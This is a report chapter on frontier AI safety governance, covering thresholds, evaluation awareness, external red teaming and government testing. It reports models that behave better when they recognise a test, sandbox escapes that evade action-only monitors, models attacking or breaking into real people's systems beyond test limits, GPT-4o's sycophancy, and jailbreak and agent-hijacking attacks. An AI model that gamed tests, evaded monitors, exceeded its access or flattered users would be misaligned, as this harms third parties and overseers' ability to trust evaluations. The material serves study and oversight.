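Anthropic used to attach a numbered set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), to each band of capability. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Until May 2025, Anthropic could rule out this capability in every model it released.

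It could not do so for Claude Opus 4. In one test described in that model's system card, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders gave the internet group an average of 25 per cent, plus or minus 13 points, and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent, plus or minus 13, which is about 2.5 times as high. The group with a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 1.7 times as high as the internet group.

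Anthropic had estimated beforehand that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would add minimal risk and that one of five times or more would add a lot. Opus 4 fell below the lower threshold, but the margins of error were too wide for a company to safely treat that result as permission to proceed as usual. If both true scores lay at the edges of their margins, the improvement could be as small as 1.3 times (50 against 38) or as large as 6.3 times (76 against 12). The test could also overstate the risk, because someone who can write a plan may not be able to carry out the laboratory work, or understate it, because a determined attacker would take much longer than two days.

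Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it launched Opus 4. It called the step precautionary and provisional, and said it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold. More study might have settled the question but would have delayed the launch. Anthropic released Sonnet 4, which it considered clearly below the threshold, under the older, lighter protections.

The safeguards had two parts. The first was meant to stop users from getting help with weapons. Filters called constitutional classifiers checked what users typed and what the model wrote in real time, and blocked a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic added a bug bounty and monitoring to catch the jailbreaks that got through. The second part protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data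 made it harder to copy such large files unnoticed.

Red teaming had given Anthropic some reason to trust its filters. In a study the company published in early 2025, classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. But when the company then invited the public to attack a demonstration version, someone found a universal jailbreak within days. Because a skilled person could still beat the filters, the package included detection and repair as well as blocking.

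This is the best documented case of a threshold working as intended. The framework required Anthropic to check whether its model had crossed the threshold, and when the company could not rule that out, it added protection despite the inconvenience. The decision was relatively easy because the safeguards were nearly ready. They took some computing power and blocked some harmless biology questions, but Anthropic kept its launch date. A harder test would be a model that crossed a threshold before the safeguards existed.

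### Companies write and revise their own thresholds

Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before the ASL-3 announcement. Version 2.2 of its policy, in effect from 14 May 2025, removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard had to stop. Anthropic may have had sound reasons, since employees with deep access are very hard to defend against. But when a company changes a standard shortly before having to meet it, it invites the suspicion that it fitted the standard to the security it already had.

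Critics of frontier safety frameworks object mainly that the company chooses the risk, words the threshold, picks and grades the tests, and can amend any of it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if its rivals don't. It has since revised the policy four more times. By August 2026, its thresholds for automated research and novel weapons had both changed since the previous risk report.

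OpenAI moved in the same direction earlier. Fortune reported in April 2025 that the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Fortune noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. That part of the change is smaller than it sounds, because the old rating took safeguards into account and the new one describes what the model can do without them. Still, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

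Anthropic replies that promising to pause even if its rivals continue could make the world less safe. Developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. The argument is coherent, but any developer can use it, including the least careful. Anthropic tries to limit this misuse by requiring approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, whenever a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms.

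A second reply is that a young field learns by revising its thresholds. Nobody in 2023 knew how to test for automated research, and a threshold fixed then would probably measure the wrong thing now. Some revisions have also made the rules stricter, as Google DeepMind's tracked levels do. And companies do hold models back. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports such a pause in November 2026.

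California's law imposes some discipline by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days. The effect is limited because the document that a regulator can enforce may commit the company to less than the one it advertises. Anthropic handles statutory requirements in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law.

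On the evidence so far, the objection to calling the thresholds "fixed" is largely right, because the companies that publish them can also change them. The thresholds are still worth having, because a company that changes one leaves a dated record that employees, journalists and regulators can compare with the previous version. A company writing its first framework could make that record more useful by setting the cut-off scores before testing begins and by barring changes to a threshold while a model is being tested against it.

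### Models that recognise a test

The other objection is that a test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would elsewhere, and the newest models often suspect that they are being tested. This would be a problem even if an incorruptible outsider set every threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported an example in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

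Anthropic's own audits examine whether a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than merely considering it. An investigator looks at signals inside the model, and a judge scores whether awareness of the test shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Mythos 5.2 reached the relevant score in 43 per cent of transcripts, against 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for the earlier Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

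A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when an added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The result comes from one artificial task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds more widely, a test could understate such cheating about fivefold when the model is told that it is being tested.

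A model's awareness that it is being tested affects some tests more than others. Alignment evaluations measure what a model chooses to do, and a model that recognises the test can choose to behave well. Capability tests measure the best a model can do, so awareness distorts the result only if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. The ASL-3 trial was a capability test, and a model trying to please its testers would have tried harder. None of the figures above shows a model hiding knowledge of weapons. But Anthropic's thresholds now also cover sabotage by misaligned systems, and for that risk, evidence about a model's inclinations matters as much as evidence about its skills.

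Reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts used to give testers a partial remedy, but it is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI study, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Another test measured whether Mythos 5.2, with its usual protections off, could escape the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, which are sealed environments for running a model. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, but 45 per cent of the attempts it made succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. A safety case that relies on a model's covert capabilities being weak therefore has to be argued again for each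 new model.

The most useful reply comes from another AISI investigation, which concludes that testers should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

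A failed test can justify stronger safeguards much more firmly than a passed test can justify weaker ones, since a model may behave well only when it knows it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test.

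Developers have also begun to look beyond formal tests. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use and runs automated auditors to look for misbehaviour, as AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) summarises, and since November it has described safeguards for each stage from research to release. More simply, a red team can make its test data and tool responses realistic, then run the same scenario with and without a line telling the model it is being tested. If the two failure rates differ, the model's clean results in that scenario deserve less weight in the safety case.

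## The case for testing by outsiders

A company can make its tests realistic and fix its cut-off scores in advance, but it still chooses the tests, runs them and reports the results. Advocates of external testing object that employees share their employer's assumptions about how people will use a product, and that their careers depend on its launch. Even honest employees can therefore miss or understate problems. The retailer's red team might never try the shopping assistant in Polish because nobody on the team speaks it, or might rate a leak as medium severity because of pressure to meet the launch date. On this view, a programme is trustworthy only if people whom the company does not control test the system.

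*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), says third-party research is essential so that companies "do not grade their own homework". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also asks for verifiable evidence instead of "institutional faith".

Supporters of outside testing argue that outsiders find failures that staff miss and that the public can believe outsiders more readily. A company can get the first benefit from testers it hires and binds to secrecy. To get the second, it needs testers who can publish a bad result without its permission, and far fewer companies have accepted that.

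### How OpenAI runs an external operation

OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. At first it recruited them before each major release. In 2023 it set up the Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of experts in fields such as chemistry, law, child safety and linguistics. Applicants needed no experience with AI, but OpenAI looked for people without conflicts of interest. It paid members for each project, usually under a non-disclosure agreement, and some of the work could stay confidential indefinitely. A member might contribute as little as five hours a year, which is enough time for a chemist to notice a dangerous answer but not to learn a system as well as a persistent attacker would.

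Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outsiders from 29 countries who spoke 45 languages between them, according to its submission in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Microsoft's in-house team, by comparison, covers 17 languages.

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe how the company plans external red teaming. Staff begin with a threat model, listing the areas where they expect new abilities, have seen problems before or foresee heavy use. For each area, they ask who might be harmed, and by whom or what. They then choose testers to suit those areas. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and bias.

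The outsiders can refine or widen the list, but staff write the first draft, even though the outsiders are supposed to correct the staff's assumptions. OpenAI does it this way because only staff have seen the early results. When the aim is to discover new risks, the company partly makes up for the staff's influence by letting testers explore with open-ended instructions.

The next decision is which version of the model the testers get, and when. Each has a drawback:

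- A version without safeguards shows what the model can do early enough to influence its training. It is also awkward to use, may understate the finished model's abilities, and says little about how safe the product will be.
- A version with some safeguards lets testers check whether the model refuses harmful requests, but it still differs from what customers will get.
- A nearly finished version has the filters too, though it may lack the monitoring and account bans that the company applies after launch.
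- The released product has everything, but by then users have it as well.

A company that can afford only one round should therefore decide what it most needs to know. The retailer wants to know whether customers can see each other's addresses, so it should pay for testing of the nearly finished assistant. GPT-4o's testers tested several versions of the model over several months.

Testers also need access to the model. OpenAI has given them direct programming access, which lets them send many inputs quickly, and the ordinary product, which shows them what a user would see. It has also used a platform that displays several answers side by side. The instructions describe the model, its known weaknesses and existing safeguards, the risks to concentrate on, and how to record results. Each report usually contains the exact prompt and answer, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons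 for that rating. Ahmad and colleagues do not include the success rate in their list of common elements, although an engineer needs it to tell a real flaw from a fluke.

Staff check each example in the testers' reports against company policy. Some clearly break a rule, but when existing policy doesn't cover an example, the company must write a new rule or change how it wants the model to behave. GPT-4o's testers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice by accident. OpenAI added safeguards and built a test that detects when the model uses a voice other than the approved ones.

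Turning findings into repeatable tests keeps an expensive exercise useful for longer. For DALL-E 3, outsiders found gaps in the protections against misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI gave their prompts to GPT-4 as examples for writing many more. A second automated step checked whether the language model that passes requests to the image generator either refused each bad request or rewrote it adequately. The company could then rerun the test cheaply on later versions, though like any benchmark it misses problems it wasn't designed to detect.

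### The limits OpenAI admits

Ahmad and colleagues list six limits. Findings go out of date as the company updates its models. The work takes a lot of money and staff time, so smaller organisations may not manage it at scale. Testers can suffer psychological harm from the material, so the paper recommends mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. A newly discovered attack could help criminals if it leaks. Testers with research or business interests gain an unfair advantage from seeing a model early. As models become more capable, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

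The shortage of specialists will probably get worse. A company can pay for more hours or for counselling, but it cannot quickly train more virologists.

More importantly, the paper concludes that red teaming must go together with "externally specified thresholds" and with accountability for the risks it uncovers. When OpenAI runs the red teaming, outsiders report what they find and OpenAI decides what to do about it. The 2023 announcement of the network likewise described it as a complement to outside governance such as third-party audits.

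### Testing with governments

Government institutes do not depend on fees from AI companies, and they can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and hacking. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the best evidence that they find problems a company has missed. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

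In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI had early access and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws that, in certain circumstances, could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought OpenAI's defences made the flaws useless, but then found a way to combine them with an attack on the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

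OpenAI's internal testing had missed the flaws, and finding them required people who understood both ordinary software and AI agents. The attack depended on more than the model, which also supports Microsoft's case for testing whole products.

The UK's AISI worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025 it attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with fewer restrictions, internal policies and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off account bans for the testers. The two met about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI fixed product settings, retrained filters and corrected how it enforced its rules.

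By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated methods, and developing them set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have been banned first. Some of the earlier failures would also have been much harder to find without inside access. This account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in reporting success, though it has since reported a worse result. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) says AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that produced prohibited hacking help across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

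Such testing has become routine for the largest American developers. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, and it can test in classified settings. Any changes developers then make to their products are voluntary.

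A month later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It tells agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". That release comes before the public one, so a developer who plans around the public launch date could start too late. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) incorrectly describes the period as 30 days before public release.

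Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports that officials finished the framework by their early August deadline. The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the text.

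The order says that it creates no licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, and events this summer support that reading. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, to allow time for testing, and released it to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier restricted access to two Anthropic models, and SiliconANGLE reports that it used export controls against one of them. Declining an invitation to government testing now looks risky, so a company with a model near the frontier should allow a month for it.

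Whether the framework should increase public trust is a separate question. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticises the framework's secrecy. There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret, since developers could train their models to do well on it and attackers could learn from it. Those reasons apply less well to the procedure or to a list of the models tested.

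Government institutes can publish when they choose to. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI released a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which included a benchmark of its ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). CAISI is independent of the company that made the model, but as an American government body it has an obvious interest in examining a Chinese rival's work.

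### Researchers whom nobody hired

Testers with no contract are the hardest for a company to control, and they take the largest personal risk. A researcher who gets a chatbot to produce harmful text has usually broken the terms of use. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. When Stanford HAI checked in February 2025, no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

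*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper led by Shayne Longpre, calls for a robust system through which third parties can disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers need a way to send reports that engineers can use, and a safe harbour, a promise that the company will not take legal action over research done in good faith. A useful report contains the same information as the record of an internal finding. Outsiders may not know exactly which version they tested, so the company should show it in the product or accept the date and time instead.

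The legal half of this idea has made more visible progress. On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a firm that runs bug bounties for other companies, launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. HackerOne lists the paper by Longpre and the earlier one by Klyman and colleagues among the recommendations its terms follow. CyberScoop reports that a company adopting the terms agrees not to sue researchers and to support them if somebody else does. The protection extends to AI-specific work such as getting round a model's safety rules. This fills a gap, because the US Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith hacking may not cover all AI research.

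HackerOne also advises companies not to decide on their own that a researcher acted in bad faith, and says that a company may not withdraw protection afterwards. Research aimed at extortion is not protected.

However, adoption is optional. HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour for conventional security research by default in every new programme, but each company must opt in to the AI version. A badge on the company's page shows researchers whether it has done so. HackerOne has taken up the proposal, but it is unclear how many of the large AI developers have. Adopting the terms also does not widen a programme's scope, so a company can display the badge and still exclude its most important model.

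OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026. It pays for reports of problems including agents that attackers can hijack, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to get around account controls (OpenAI, 2026). The public bounty excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for particular harms such as biological risk. The announcement does not mention legal protection.

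One of its rules could mislead a company that copied it. A hijacking attack qualifies only if it works at least half the time. The retailer's leak exposed a stranger's address in 15 per cent of attempts, so under that rule the company would reject a finding that its own staff rated high. The attack that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which worked about 50 per cent of the time, would only just have qualified. Companies need some way to avoid receiving too many unrepeatable reports, but it would be more sensible to lower the minimum rate as the harm gets worse.

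### What a company risks by letting outsiders in

Companies have good reason to be cautious about outside testing. An unreleased model is a trade secret, and a tester who knows a new jailbreak can do damage with it. The tests can also go wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond their limits in two sets of outside hacking tests. In AISI's tests, which deliberately gave the models internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol used real outside accounts and services without permission. At Irregular, a security testing firm, somebody had misconfigured an environment that should have been offline. The invented name of a target happened to match that of a real website, and the model broke into the real site.

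OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope, isolation and monitoring of outside tests. But SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during the company's own evaluations. The danger comes from testing powerful models on poorly isolated computers, whether the testers are outsiders or the company's own staff.

Cost is a more lasting difficulty, and some tests need equipment that few outsiders have. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it wanted to know whether someone could retrain them to be dangerous in biology or hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company ran the training itself and asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the process in response, then published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had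 rejected the others. Such a review is closer to an audit than to red teaming, but it costs much less than repeating the experiment, and more companies could copy it.

Testers often get too little time. In one AISI hacking evaluation, raising the limit on how much text the model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. A short test that finds nothing therefore shows only that the tester found nothing within that budget. Checking results also takes time. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After people reviewed the runs and discounted successes that came from exploiting shortcuts, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI cites both cases in its playbook and asks outside evaluators to report their budget, their tools and exactly which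 claim the test supports.

The hardest problem is that outside assessors depend on the companies whose models they test. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. But the company also decides whom to invite next time. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named only two government institutes and three private organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, as its partners for such testing. An organisation with few possible clients has a reason to soften bad news, even if nobody asks it to.

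OpenAI's contracts add to that pressure. The published excerpts require testers to get written approval before publishing their work. They define confidential information to include the output of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement itself. OpenAI says that it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo and Irregular have all published reports after such a review. Some of the published results are unfavourable to the company. Apollo found signs that GPT-5.5 had detected that it was in an alignment test in 52 per cent of the samples from one experiment, and OpenAI repeated the figure in its own playbook.

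Still, the excerpts include no deadline for approval and no way for the tester to appeal. A company that wants outsiders to believe its results could give up most of this control without losing much. It could limit its veto to trade secrets and dangerous details, promise an answer within 30 days, and let the tester say publicly that the company removed something.

### Four kinds of outsider compared

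| | Access | Independence from the company | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | Can be deep, including unreleased versions, reduced safeguards and the model's written reasoning | Weak to moderate, since the company selects them and usually pays | At OpenAI, only with written approval |
| Bug bounty participants | Usually the released product, within a set scope | They choose their own attacks, but the company decides what earns a reward | Depends on the rules of each bounty |
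| Government institutes | Often the deepest, with inside information and classified expertise | No fees from the company, but they need its cooperation and have national interests of their own | They publish some results and keep others confidential or classified |
| Auditors | Records and controls, with no need to attack the model | Strongest where the law bars financial ties, as Illinois's will | In Illinois, the company must publish a redacted report |

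None of the four kinds of outside tester combines deep access with full independence and freedom to publish. Companies attach conditions when they share secrets, and people who are free to publish mostly have the same access as any customer. A frontier developer therefore needs several kinds of tester. Paid specialists and government institutes are the best at finding serious flaws before launch, while legally protected researchers whom the company has not hired are the best check on whether it has told the truth about those flaws afterwards.

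The retailer has fewer choices, because no government institute is likely to test a shopping assistant. It could hire an outsider to test the nearly finished version, under a contract that lets the tester publish once the company has fixed the flaws or a set period has passed. It could also give the public an address for reporting flaws and promise not to sue people who report in good faith. The promise costs almost nothing, but staff have to read the reports.

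## Who the red team reports to and who can stop a release

Companies disagree about who should act on a finding, whether it comes from a government institute, a bounty hunter or their own staff. Some treat the red team as an adviser to the product's owner, who weighs its findings against the launch date, the cost of repairs and what customers want. Others want any finding above a certain severity to block the release until engineers fix the problem or someone other than the product's owner signs an exception.

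There is a reasonable case for letting the red team advise on a release but not stop it. Microsoft's red team concluded that attackers can break every system, so a team with a veto could delay any product indefinitely by continuing to test it. The product's owner may also know things that the testers don't, such as how many mistakes the existing call centre will keep making until the product replaces it. Giving the decision to one person also makes it clear who is to blame if it goes wrong.

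But that person has a launch date to meet, and perhaps a bonus that depends on it. An owner who can overrule any finding will be most tempted to overrule the ones that cost the most to fix. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal published by GovAI, goes furthest in limiting that discretion. Whenever a frontier model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain research and development, and other developers would pause related work once they learned of the failure. Work would resume only under certain conditions, after the capability had been analysed and new precautions taken.

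A company can block releases without giving its red team a veto by writing down in advance how severe a problem must be to stop a launch and who may make an exception. The red team then only has to establish the facts. OpenAI had no such rule for the problem it encountered in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used to update the personality of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, every few months. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how one update got through review. The new version did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the update to a small share of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the test results over the testers' impressions and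 launched the update.

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach a great many people.

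Training was part of the cause. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early view was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the sycophancy because it mostly measured whether users liked the model, and users tend to like flattery. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in the launch process measured it.

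This case is weaker evidence that companies ignore their red teams than people often assume. The people who doubted the update were model designers doing informal "vibe checks". OpenAI reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new kinds of product. Nobody doing the hands-on tests had named sycophancy as the problem, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. A rule that blocked launches over unresolved high-severity findings would not have stopped this update, because nobody had recorded a finding. The testers lacked a way to turn a hunch into a test before the launch date.

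OpenAI changed its process within a week of the rollback. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress. The company promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and when an A/B test looked good. It also added sycophancy tests, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to describe the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

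These are sensible changes, and they move OpenAI from treating testers' concerns as advice towards letting them block a release. But the company did not name the person who approves a model's behaviour or explain what testers can do if that person overrules them.

### What practitioners in China reported

Pressure to approve a product can start well before the launch decision. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red team generative AI or work closely with those who do. The researchers recruited them through sites such as LinkedIn and WeChat and through referrals from other participants.

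Ren and colleagues count 11 participants for whom testing started after developers had built the software, and four for whom it started just before public release. These add up to 15 of the 17 people interviewed, probably because the researchers used the first two interviews to improve their questions and counted only the other 15 as the formal study. If so, the shares are 73 per cent and 27 per cent, and nobody in the formal study described testing that began early.

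Even those figures should be read with care. Five of the 15 participants were university researchers, who may have had no product to launch, and only six worked on AI risks inside technology companies. The paper does not divide the two counts by employer, so all five researchers could be among the 11, which would leave only six people from companies or government projects in that group. The two counts may also overlap, since a team that tests just before release is testing finished software. In that case, the timing for four participants is unknown.

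Ren and colleagues name three patterns that weaken red teams. The first is organisational resistance, where managers push back against findings that would force an expensive redesign. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the "blue team", the people defending the system, should be allowed to win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team broke into the system behind a weather-prediction product and paused its sensors. The team also made up reports of weather disasters, which the company's leaders at first thought might work as social media promotion. Later the leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders had no way to repair the flaw.

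In the second pattern, organisational inertia, a red team finds little because of how the company has set it up. Testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for flaws where those colleagues have already defended it. One manager told the team to use its imagination instead of trying published attacks, on the assumption, which only a retest could have confirmed, that engineers had already fixed anything documented online.

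The paper calls the third "organisational mediocracy". A company finds real harms and is willing to act, but fixes only the worst of them to keep regulators away. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the chatbot repeat them. An engineer at an online shopping company said the firm would not be the least compliant on AI safety but would "aim to be the second least". Staff at a company making a therapy product did better, arranging for a human counsellor to follow up when a volunteer tester showed signs of distress.

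This sample can show that such pressures exist and how they work, but not how common they are. People who recruit their own contacts tend to bring in others with similar experiences, and those with a grievance may be keener to talk. More than half of the participants had worked in red teaming for less than a year. Government agencies' lists of sensitive terms also reflect conditions in China. Most importantly, the study did not compare these teams with teams that had more authority, so it cannot show that a different reporting line would have protected anyone.

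Hiring an outside firm to red team does not help much if the client can end the test when it goes badly. Of two testers who worked for outsourcing firms, one had a boss who wanted the defenders to win, and the other had a client who stopped the attacks. The first also described a government project in which six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers.

### Product, security, safety office or board

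A red team that reports to the head of the product gets involved early and hears about changes quickly. That is an advantage, given how late most of the testing in China came. Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development, partly because a design is cheaper to change before the company has paid for it. Product teams can also find serious problems themselves, as the developers of Microsoft's image generator did. The weakness of this arrangement is that the person who sets the red team's priorities, and probably its leader's pay, also wants to launch the product.

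A red team under information security, like NVIDIA's, belongs to a department whose objections tend to be taken seriously. But a security chief may see little reason to delay a chatbot's release because it flatters people, since flattery involves no intrusion or data theft. Under this arrangement, GPT-4o's flattery problem might not have counted as a finding.

In *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, Janssen (2026) suggests dividing the work by what the team is testing. Penetration tests should belong with the head of information security, tests of a model's output with AI safety or technical teams, and tests of the company's oversight with its risk function or a board committee. The board or senior executives should hear about challenges to the AI strategy, such as whether the company could survive losing its model supplier.

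A separate safety office considers a wider range of risks than a security team and has no product to sell. OpenAI uses a version of this for its most serious risks. Under its Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, but the framework forbids releasing a model above its "High" threshold without sufficient safeguards. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. A separate safety office depends heavily on the executive who funds it, and it may learn about a product too late if nobody is required to tell it.

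Reporting to the board gives a red team the most protection from managers. Janssen has the strictest rules for this. A board committee commissions the test and records its scope in the minutes, and the product's sponsor cannot narrow that scope. If managers deny the team access to something, the refusal counts as a finding. Managers may correct factual errors in the report but may not delete or soften findings, and their response goes in a separate document. The board then approves the plan, approves it with conditions, defers it, sends it back for redesign or rejects it.

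Janssen wrote these rules for testing the assumptions behind an AI strategy, and acknowledges that nobody has tried them across organisations. They would also be far too slow for most products, because no board could consider every product that a company of Microsoft's size releases in a year. Directors may lack the technical knowledge to judge a finding, so they could come to rely on the managers the arrangement was meant to bypass.

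The best compromise for most companies is probably a red team in the security department or a safety office, with a written right to take serious disputes to a board committee. The ban on editing findings is worth copying whatever the reporting line, because it takes very little to adopt. It would have been useful to know who had the authority to end a test early in the Chinese cases, since organisation charts rarely show this.

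### The White House Accord

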